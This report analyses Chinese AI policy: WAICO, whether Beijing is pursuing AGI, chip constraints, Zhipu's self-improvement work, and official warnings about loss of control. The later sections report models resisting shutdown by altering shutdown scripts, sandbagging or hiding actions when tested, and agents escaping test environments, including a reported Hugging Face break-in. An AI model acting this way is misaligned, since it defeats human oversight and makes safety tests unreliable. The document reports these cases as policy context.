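RCC also lists common technical standards and compatibility between countries' systems. Neither source mentions a power to inspect data centres, audit developers or punish a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends inspectors to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Xinhua says membership will bring no "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development, and presents this as an advantage of joining. That wording leaves room for limits that members later consider necessary,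 and a body that sets standards could take on shared safety tests. But the United States was not among the founding signatories, and without its consent WAICO could not check American laboratories even if it had inspectors.

### The American plan of July 2025

The White House published its own AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, three days before China published its plan. Yao lists the US plan's three parts as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The two governments want many of the same things, including data centres, wider use of AI, open models and foreign customers, and neither plan caps frontier training.

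The American and Chinese plans differ most in how they describe other countries. The American plan openly describes a race for global dominance and calls for selling complete packages of American AI to allies and tightening export controls. The Chinese plan refers to solidarity and calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The American plan also proposes location checks on advanced chips to keep them away from adversaries. This is closer to verification than anything in the Chinese plan, but its purpose is to deny chips to a rival, and it could help verify an agreement with that rival only if the rival cooperated.

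Ng and Chan report that the United States leads its own group, the Pax Silica framework on AI supply chains, which includes Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. They quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

### A real offer, a bid for influence, or both

Poorer countries have good reasons to take the Chinese offer seriously. Most of them have no frontier developer, and the best American models are expensive and closed. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download and adapt. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Yao reports that in Malaysia, the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Costigan thinks China's promise to protect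 developing countries from exclusion probably matters more to them than to policymakers in Washington.

The Malaysian example also shows what China gains. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese chips and builds its public services on Chinese models will find it costly to switch. Schaefer calls WAICO a "pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its chips, models and software. She considers the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to build technology organisations, but wants to see a broader range of members before she accepts that it is gaining ground. Chatham House sees a bid to write the rules, with cheap open models as the main attraction.

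The wording of the documents supports this view. The 2025 plan calls for removing barriers to technology but for an open flow only of "non-sensitive" resources, so China can keep whatever it considers sensitive. Yao complains that export controls and technology alliances make it harder to supply global public goods, which turns an argument about aid into an argument against American chip controls. If Beijing regards those controls as an attempt to hold it back, it may well suspect the same motive behind an American proposal to cap computing power.

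Self-interested help can still be useful. A clinic can benefit from a free Chinese model even if the developer hopes to sell it computing time later. Yao favours the Chinese approach but warns against creating "new forms of technological dependency" and wants countries to develop their own data, specialists and safety tests. By that standard, whether a country can run and repair its systems after the Chinese engineers leave is a better measure of the offer than the number of training places.

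China's policy on model weights will be a harder test. Chatham House, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether foreign users should still be able to download the companies' models. Beijing may be worried about safety, about rivals copying the technology, or both. If it restricted downloads, other countries would keep the models they already have but would have to rent newer ones from China, which could then raise the price or cut them off.

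## Whether China's leadership is also pursuing AGI

The 15th Five-Year Plan encourages work on paths to AGI, and several of China's best-known AI companies name AGI as their goal. Analysts disagree about whether the leadership shares that goal. Some think Beijing is not racing to AGI, while others think it is pursuing AGI and diffusion together, or that "China" has no single aim. The record of 2025 and 2026 best fits a government that funds AGI research along several routes and lets companies go further, but has not organised a crash programme to reach AGI first.

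### One Chinese term for two ideas

The dispute is partly about how to translate 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that handles several kinds of task without matching people at most of them. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for developing 通用人工智能. In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate about this between an imaginary Believer and Sceptic. The Believer argues that the Politburo must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about it then. The Sceptic points to a *People's Daily* article from a couple of months later that referred to the meeting and contrasted the term with specialised AI.

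The wording of the 2026 plan is harder to explain away. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the planners list 通用人工智能 separately from "general-purpose large models", so the term should mean AGI here.

That distinction also weakens part of the opposing case. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Johnson (2025) treats both an industry ministry meeting on general-purpose large models and the AI Plus targets for agents as AGI policy. But a factory can use a general-purpose model or an agent that falls far short of human ability, and Document No. 11, which set those targets, does not mention AGI.

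### The case that Beijing is not racing

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke report that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent. These advisers think today's methods are a promising step but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and the two researchers saw no signs of a "Manhattan-type Project", a concentrated state effort like the American one that built the atomic bomb.

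China's domestic problems make a focus on adoption plausible. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, notes that the population has shrunk for four years in a row and that the number of people over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots and factory software could ease a shortage of workers long before anyone builds AGI. American Affairs suggests that the emphasis on adoption may be a sincere, and possibly correct, judgement about where the benefits of AI will fall.

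Some Chinese scholars are also sceptical of American talk of superintelligence. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises an article by Jiang Yuhao, who argues that heavy spending on AI has brought few efficiency gains outside the information technology sector, especially in America. His argument also raises a problem for Beijing, because AI Plus depends on such gains reaching ordinary industries.

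Budgets are better evidence than articles, because they cost something. ChinaTalk's Sceptic makes much of them:

- The government's early AI "megaproject" spent about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.
- An MIIT funding round that named AGI as a focus asked for data centres with just 1,024 processors by 2025. The ministry grouped AGI with the metaverse and humanoid robots.
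- The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, for everything from chips to biomanufacturing. Stargate, an American data-centre project, was aiming for $100 billion a year.

ChinaTalk judged that the Sceptic had won, particularly on government policy.

The spending gap was still wide in 2026. American Affairs puts China's national AI investment fund at 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced AI spending of $650 billion for the year, about 79 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets one state fund against four companies' budgets and leaves out heavy spending by provinces and Chinese companies. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that the Chinese state has bet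 on AGI at anything like the American scale. They cannot show whether the state does not believe in AGI or lacks the means to pursue it at that scale.

### The case that Beijing wants both

Researchers at CSET accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but write that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They find support for several routes to AGI at once: large models like those built in American laboratories, brain-inspired AI (which borrows from the workings of biological brains), and systems that connect computers to living brains. Many leading Chinese scientists favour embodied AI, in which a machine learns by acting in the physical world.

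Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), describes how the embodied route should work in a passage that Qian quotes. Engineers build a "brain" that can handle language and images, and give it hands and feet. The machine uses an internal model of the world to predict what its actions will do, then acts and learns from the result. A robot that squeezed an egg too hard, for example, would update its model and try a lighter grip. If enough such cycles led to human-level intelligence, China's factories and robot makers would give it an advantage in getting there.

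Johnson's best evidence is a set of public bodies and programmes with AGI in their names. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city government and the science ministry, to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including embodied and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI plan, and Shanghai began its own programme in April 2025. These efforts cost money and give staff a mission, so they are stronger evidence than a phrase in a speech. ChinaTalk's Sceptic replies that the details of local plans mostly concern health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

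Robot funding is particularly hard to interpret because robots could be a step towards AGI or a replacement for retiring workers. Qian thinks officials are probably funding them to replace workers. She also finds that state-backed laboratories describe AGI research in the language of AI Plus to fit official priorities. Some money labelled AI Plus therefore supports AGI research, and ordinary applications receive some of the money labelled AGI.

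Qian adds that Zheng Nanning, the computer-vision specialist who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, has his own theory of AGI. It holds that a machine must be able to sense its physical and social surroundings, act in them and adjust to what it finds. Zheng may have presented this theory to the Politburo, though nobody outside has the text of his lecture. Helen Toner, by contrast, had seen the choice of a computer-vision specialist as a sign that the leaders were not especially interested in the newest AI.

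Johnson goes too far when he treats a company's ambition as the state's. He quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and presents this as a sign that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. Wu's remark is good evidence about Alibaba, but it would be evidence about the Party only if officials had approved or repeated it.

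### Several races, and no single Chinese actor

Brookings describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. ChinaTalk concluded in its debate that asking whether China is racing "assumes a monolith where none exists". Start-up founders dreamed of AGI, while officials wanted practical results and investors wavered.

This view explains the mixed evidence better than the two alternatives do. But it could fit almost any evidence, since any new AGI project can be counted as one more actor's choice. The Party can also override companies when it cares enough, so their freedom to pursue AGI reflects at least official tolerance. The remaining questions are what the companies want and whether the state is moving towards the companies' goals.

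### What the companies say

- **DeepSeek.** Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", as ChinaTalk reported. He repeated the commitment to investors in May 2026, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. In July the company was putting AGI research ahead of its products, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*.
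- **Moonshot AI.** Chief executive Yang Zhilin considers AGI the one goal worth pursuing over the coming decade, according to ChinaTalk.
- **Alibaba.** Wu has also made a business case. He expects AGI to be capable of over 80% of what people can do, and since wages make up half of the world's output, he thinks it would create the largest industry in the world.
- **Tencent.** Its chief AI scientist, formerly of OpenAI, wants to build AGI, according to a news story reposted on a blog, *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026).
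- **Zhipu.** In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, announced an internal plan for AGI research called "Touch High", which TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) describes.

Baidu has been more doubtful. Its chief executive, Robin Li, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034.

The companies may also mean something more modest by AGI than their American rivals do. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of field reports from the Shanghai conference, found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. jacquesthibs has the similar impression that the companies are coming to believe in human-level AI but not superintelligence. Wu is a clear exception.

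### Self-improving AI

American laboratories increasingly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes the usual reasoning that whoever reaches AGI first would gain an unassailable lead. A government that accepted this reasoning would have little reason to compare AI to electricity.

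Chinese developers now discuss recursive self-improvement in front of officials. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. Chow reports that major policymakers and investors filled the room. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

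Zhipu's public statements go furthest. In September 2026 it raised about $5 billion and told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* explains the three parts of the plan. Models would produce and check their own training data. Agents would turn real tasks into exercises for the next model, with tests to grade them. The models would also improve the software they run on.

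陈's *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI* (2026) reports that 60% of Zhipu's new funding has to pay for self-improvement, the next model, large-scale training, computing capacity and the systems that serve customers. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) overstates the commitment by describing that 60% as aimed at self-improvement. A stock-exchange filing is still stronger evidence than an interview, because investors can hold the company to it.

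Zhipu has already tried the third part. It moved its GLM-5.3-Flash model onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips and had it serving all customer traffic within two weeks. An agent running on a sister model did most of the work, 第一财经 reported. In one case, the agent traced a delay through two programming languages to a lock that the software never released. Fixing this cut the time spent moving data from over 30% of running time to under 1%. By the end, the whole system handled about three times as much work as at the start.

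People still set the goals, designed the tests and reviewed every risky change. The agent improved how a finished model answers users but did not train a better model. Tang wrote that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement, although "the smallest loop" existed. By November he was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it brought new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

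Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do all this. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, nearly five times what it was a year earlier, and most of it came from selling access to its models. A better coding model brings in more customers whether or not it leads to AGI. Talk of AGI can also attract investors, and Qian notes that Zhang Peng described his robot loop shortly before Zhipu went public. Liang's case is more convincing because putting research ahead of products means giving up sales.

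### State money in DeepSeek

In October 2026 DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion, in its second funding round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported the details, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarises. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. This made the Chinese state a substantial backer of a company whose founder has repeatedly told investors that he wants AGI.

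This is the clearest sign that the state is moving towards the companies, but the list of investors makes it weaker evidence. The national AI fund put in 1 billion yuan, the same as before, out of roughly 28 billion yuan of state money. Most of the rest came from bodies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, two securities firms and China Life, an insurer. They may have followed a political instruction or wanted shares in a famous company. Graylin says DeepSeek's valuation depends partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success, which would attract cautious state investors even if none of them believed in AGI.

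### How close Chinese models are

VandeHei, citing CSIS, puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and adds that nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap. In mid-September 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 45 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score of any Chinese model at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 had surprised foreign observers that summer. The Wire China blamed the surprise on analysts who took Beijing's interest in economic growth as proof that Chinese developers were not working at the frontier.

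Chinese developers have been less sure of their progress. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* covers a summit on AGI that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in January 2026. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* quotes Tang as saying there that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed". Some of China's progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation. According to Brookings, distillation is only part of the explanation, since Chinese developers also publish real innovations.

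Good Chinese models are evidence of what the companies can do, but they are little evidence of what the leadership believes. They do affect how much a lead matters. A half-year delay matters little to a manufacturer waiting for better software, but it could matter a lot if AI had begun to improve itself.

### Whether scarce chips explain the framing

China's emphasis on diffusion may be self-serving, because a country that cannot get enough advanced chips to win a training race has good reason to say that another race matters more. Qian makes a similar argument about scientists. If computing power decides who reaches AGI, Chinese laboratories are in serious trouble, so their scientists have an incentive to favour theories in which robots and physical data count for more.

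China does have a shortage of advanced AI chips. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Frontier training therefore still relied largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which Chinese developers used through partners abroad. Huawei compensates by linking up to 8,192 of its weaker chips to work like one large computer. Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though managing it takes extra engineering time.

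The State Council called AI an economic engine in 2017, about five years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so chip shortages caused by those restrictions cannot have produced that framing. But few governments were talking about AGI in 2017, so the early plan doesn't show what Beijing would say today if it had all the chips it wanted.

Behaviour when chips become available is a better test. The table sets out what each motive would lead one to expect.

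| Situation | If Beijing is convinced that diffusion matters most | If Beijing wants to race but lacks chips | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington allows sales of better chips | Buys what industry needs, or protects Chinese chip makers | Buys as many as possible for training | Beijing limited imports |
| Chinese firms have many chips at home | Spreads them among many users | Gathers them in a few huge training clusters | Widely scattered in 2024; some large clusters by 2026 |
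| Developers can rent foreign chips | Has little reason to help | Encourages them to rent | Developers rent; the state's role is unclear |

The first row contains the most useful evidence. Brookings reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, a chip better than those China could make, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage within a year or two would want every H200 it could get. Beijing's willingness to accept slower progress in order to build a stronger industry is strong evidence against the idea that it would race to AGI if only it had the chips.

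Preferring Chinese-made chips doesn't prove that China's leaders disbelieve in AGI. They may expect a long race, in which a country that depends on American chips could lose access to them when it needs them most. Beijing's city government shows the same preference on a small scale. American Affairs reports that the city refunds 40% of a firm's bill for computing on Chinese-made chips but only 30% for foreign ones.

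ChinaTalk's Sceptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. The chips went instead to many small centres, some badly underused. The Sceptic attributes this to a lack of belief in AGI, but poor planning and competition between provinces could have had the same result. By September 2026 Zhipu was using more than 100,000 Chinese chips, but to answer users rather than for a single training run. 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) reports that the cost per unit of text came close to that of mainstream Nvidia systems. Domestic chips thus seem to be good enough for spreading AI through the economy sooner than for frontier training, which gives Beijing a practical reason to keep emphasising diffusion.

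Chinese AI companies act as if chips are their main constraint. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through its second fundraising round, partly because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and partly to protect itself against an AI bubble. Moonshot has allegedly used Blackwell chips in South-East Asia. Chip scarcity therefore explains a good deal about how Chinese developers work, but much less about how the state describes AI.

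### What Beijing might be hiding

A government that wanted a decisive lead might keep quiet about it, so silence is weak evidence that it isn't seeking one. Qian gives two examples of work that looks like AI self-improvement but isn't described that way. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published a system in 2025 that feeds records of an agent's work back into the training of its model. The institute claimed that the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It linked the work to the AI Plus targets and did not mention recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think either was trying to deceive anyone, and automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

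Openness is more informative, because publishing models helps rivals. Loke argues in the reports from Shanghai that Beijing's support for sharing AI implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. A state that believed this would be unlikely to let its best developers publish models for rivals to copy. The argument would be much weaker if Beijing adopted the limits it has discussed on foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones. A limit on unreleased models would suggest that officials see them as strategic assets as well as products to sell. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July, however, that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing.

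None of these analysts documents a secret national AGI project. Even Johnson, who considers AGI central to Beijing's strategy, describes an effort spread across ministries, provinces, institutes and companies. A very large programme would be hard to conceal completely because it would need chips, electricity and well-known researchers. A small team using rented computers would be much easier to hide, so the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that one exists.

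### AI in war

The economic documents leave out most of AI's potential uses for China's armed forces, which military texts discuss more directly. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in July 2026 Xi asked the Politburo for more military use of unmanned and intelligent systems.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined nearly 350 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. The buyers wanted systems for autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance, maintenance, electronic warfare and similar tasks, none of which requires AGI. These contracts are old and exclude secret purchases, but they fit the diffusion view well, since an army gains from such tools by spreading them through many units.

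China's security services see another kind of threat. VandeHei reports that the spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger political security. His concern was public opinion and the Party's hold on power.

Cyber operations fit the diffusion view least well, because a tool for breaking into military networks needs few users. Such a tool also does not have to resemble AGI. Chinese leaders could therefore doubt every American prediction about superintelligence and still have a military reason for wanting to know what a rival was training.

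## Official warnings about losing control of AI

Chinese officials use one phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, for several different dangers. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety, as in a car's brakes, and security, as in a bank's locks. "Controllable" leaves open who should be in control and what might take control away from them. Officials have at least three worries in mind when they use the phrase:

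| Worry | What could go wrong | Who should keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Political and social stability | Forged videos and mass-produced rumours turn people against each other or the Party | The Party and the state |
| Security against attack | Hackers or foreign spies use AI to steal data or shut down a power grid | The system's owner, and China as a country |
| Escape from human control | An AI system pursues a goal of its own and resists attempts to stop it | People in general |

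Suppose a city lets an AI agent run its water supply. Someone forging a video to claim that the water is poisoned would be an example of the first kind of problem, and a foreign hacker taking over the agent would be an example of the second. The agent disabling its own off switch because a shutdown would interrupt its work would be an example of the third.

The phrase alone does not show which worry an official has in mind. In June 2026, the People's Daily article *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) quoted Xi on guarding against AI's potential risks to protect "the people's interests and national security". Those words fit the first two worries at least as well as the third. Only texts that describe AI escaping control are good evidence that officials fear this.

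### Three versions of a safety framework

The most detailed descriptions of loss of control come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The frameworks sort risks and recommend responses, but they are not laws. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

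The table's entries for the first two versions come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and the entry for the third comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | What it adds on loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
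| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown already, and AI shows a "self-accelerating" trend |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the framework shows growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They describe the framework as a guide to how China's technical experts and policy advisers see AI risks, but it is less direct evidence of the Politburo's views.

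The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The idea that AI might endanger humanity had therefore appeared in Chinese official circles before *Qiushi* printed it in November 2026.

The Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, also covered the subject. On 9 January 2026 it ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, spoke with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Peng began with people's enthusiasm for AGI and then turned to superintelligence, using a separate Chinese term for each, so the dialogue treated superintelligence as a topic in its own right. But a dialogue between two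 named people carries much less authority than an editorial.

In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

### What officials said in September 2026

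Three official statements on AI risk appeared on 13 and 14 September 2026, and each had a different emphasis.

The first was an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine on internet policy. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese finance site, lists his six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts to threaten political security.
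2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more automatic.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and careless Chinese users leak it.
4. Some countries use their technological lead and export controls to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and outdated laws make society harder to govern.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

The first and fifth risks concern stability, and the other four concern foreign states, spies and hackers. None is about AI escaping human control. As The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out, Chen does not mention human extinction. This is partly because his ministry deals with spies and political threats. When discussing cyberattacks, however, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI fights AI. He therefore had reason to worry about a rival's most advanced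 models even if they obeyed their owners perfectly.

The next day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI lab heads who had called for slower AI development. The report could easily give the impression that Beijing dismisses warnings about runaway AI.

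Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that Guo was answering a question about an essay in which Amodei also warned against a Chinese lead in AI and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Guo may have meant the predictions of disaster, the hostility towards China or both. Neither government welcomed the call for a slowdown. Trump had played it down the day before, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", a reason Guo did not give.

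TC260 released Framework 3.0 on the same day as Guo's remarks, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its drafters wrote that AI algorithms had begun to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction would go beyond human prediction and control. They also cited reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused an order to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script.
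- Some noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately did worse or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The third item resembles an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chinese models can behave similarly. The Straits Times reports that in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British government test environment. The framework names no developer. It treats such behaviour as a problem for testing as well as for control, because a model that hides its abilities can pass a safety test it should fail.

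The remedies Chinese officials propose apply inside China. One expert said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the system combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. An official from the regulator's data centre admitted that routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails still had gaps. No foreign government would take part in these checks. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

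Given the framework released the same day, Guo's words fit better with a government that takes loss of control seriously but suspects American companies of using the risk to keep China behind than with one that considers the risk a fantasy. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China and the United States should slow down and let companies and researchers share safety information directly.

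### The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November

The first part of Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide includes a paragraph on risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan lists forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons whose errors could escalate a war. At the end of the paragraph, Qing Yuan calls it still more alarming that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and major risks that threaten human survival might even appear.

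The first claim is about the present, and the other two are about what might happen. An intelligence explosion usually means a rapid rise in AI's ability through recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers read the term, 智能爆发, more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The choice of meaning affects how sudden and self-driven the process sounds. Either way, Qing Yuan thinks AI might acquire the wrong goals and endanger humanity.

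The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan complains that technology keeps developing faster than governance. The essay recommends speeding up governance, with better tools for finding flaws, spotting forgeries and assessing risks. It also calls for safety "red lines" but does not specify any. It does not propose a slowdown, a limit on training or a way for one country to check another's training.

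Qing Yuan argues that rivalry between major powers has damaged trust, making it hard to advance work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan therefore recommends that countries first build trust through small projects with visible results in areas of low sensitivity: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services.

This order makes diplomatic sense but does not fit the urgency of the warning. Two countries could share flood forecasts for years without learning whether either one's models were evading their developers. If frontier models are already showing signs of escape, joint risk assessment is the most relevant item on the list, yet Qing Yuan leaves it for later. The essay does recommend long-term dialogue on the harder subjects of autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection.

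### How much weight the essay carries

Matt Sheehan considers the warning the strongest of its kind in such an authoritative outlet. He could be right even if the warning is only the journal's own opinion, because his claim is about where it appeared rather than who approved it.

The essay has some signs of official backing. Its recommendations follow the four points of Xi's July speech, and its passage on laws, monitoring, warning and response repeats the formula that Xi gave the Politburo in April 2025. TC260's Framework 3.0 had also already listed dangers to human survival among the risks that call for prompt action, so *Qiushi*'s editors could print the essay's warning without inventing a new position.

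Qing Yuan quotes Xi at several points but does not attribute the warning to him. Xi himself, in July and again in Shenzhen three days after the essay, spoke only about human control of AI. Most likely, the Party now allows officials to discuss AI as a threat to human survival but has not adopted that view as a basis for policy. The same words in a speech by Xi or a Central Committee decision would be stronger evidence that it had.

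### What the warnings do to the economic framing

The warnings have not replaced the official view of AI as an engine of economic development. Qing Yuan begins with AI's contribution to new quality productive forces and later asks governments to leave room for industry to experiment. Cowhig (2026) observes in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that China plans to advance in every area of AI despite Chen's concerns.

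The warnings do change how AI is described. Qing Yuan calls AI general-purpose, as economists do, but also says it is capable of "autonomous iteration" and unlike any existing technology. Electricity, an earlier general-purpose technology, did not redesign itself or acquire goals. An official who accepts Qing Yuan's description can still expect AI to raise productivity, but can no longer assume that it will remain a tool as earlier technologies did.

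In a single sentence, Framework 3.0 gives development and safety equal importance and makes innovation the "first priority". Elsewhere it calls safety a "bottom line" that must hold. This suggests that growth is the aim and safety is a limit on how China may pursue it. The limit has little force until officials specify what would cross it, so for now the warnings qualify the economic framing only slightly.

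A government can fear losing control of AI without believing that AI could give any country a decisive advantage over the rest. Qing Yuan accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen but presents it as a danger to everyone, and does not suggest, as some Americans do, that the first country to reach it would win.

### AI law after the November promise

China already has some binding rules on AI. The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with a new article on AI safety and development, according to Weilaiwang's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线* (2026). Agencies also issued rules that year for AI services that imitate human companions. China still has no comprehensive AI law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that officials intended to speed up work on one, and a foreign ministry official repeated the promise at the United Nations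 in August.

The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng gave the fullest outline of the legislation on 3 November. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that the comprehensive law would form the main structure, with further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards would cover an AI system's whole life, including research and development, so they could in principle apply to a model before its release. Wang also wanted developers to disclose risks promptly and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.

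Much of the outline is meant to make compliance easier for companies. Regulators would give new rules transition periods, review them regularly and change those that no longer worked. Firms could try products in regulatory "sandboxes", supervised trials with some tolerance for mistakes. The social harms Wang named included job losses, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on chatbots, but not AI escaping human control.

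Wang came closer to that subject when he discussed other countries. According to Sina's report of the press conference, he said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that a Chinese model had helped deal with one. He was probably referring to Hugging Face, which used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. He proposed that countries coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, which would help only after someone had found a fault.

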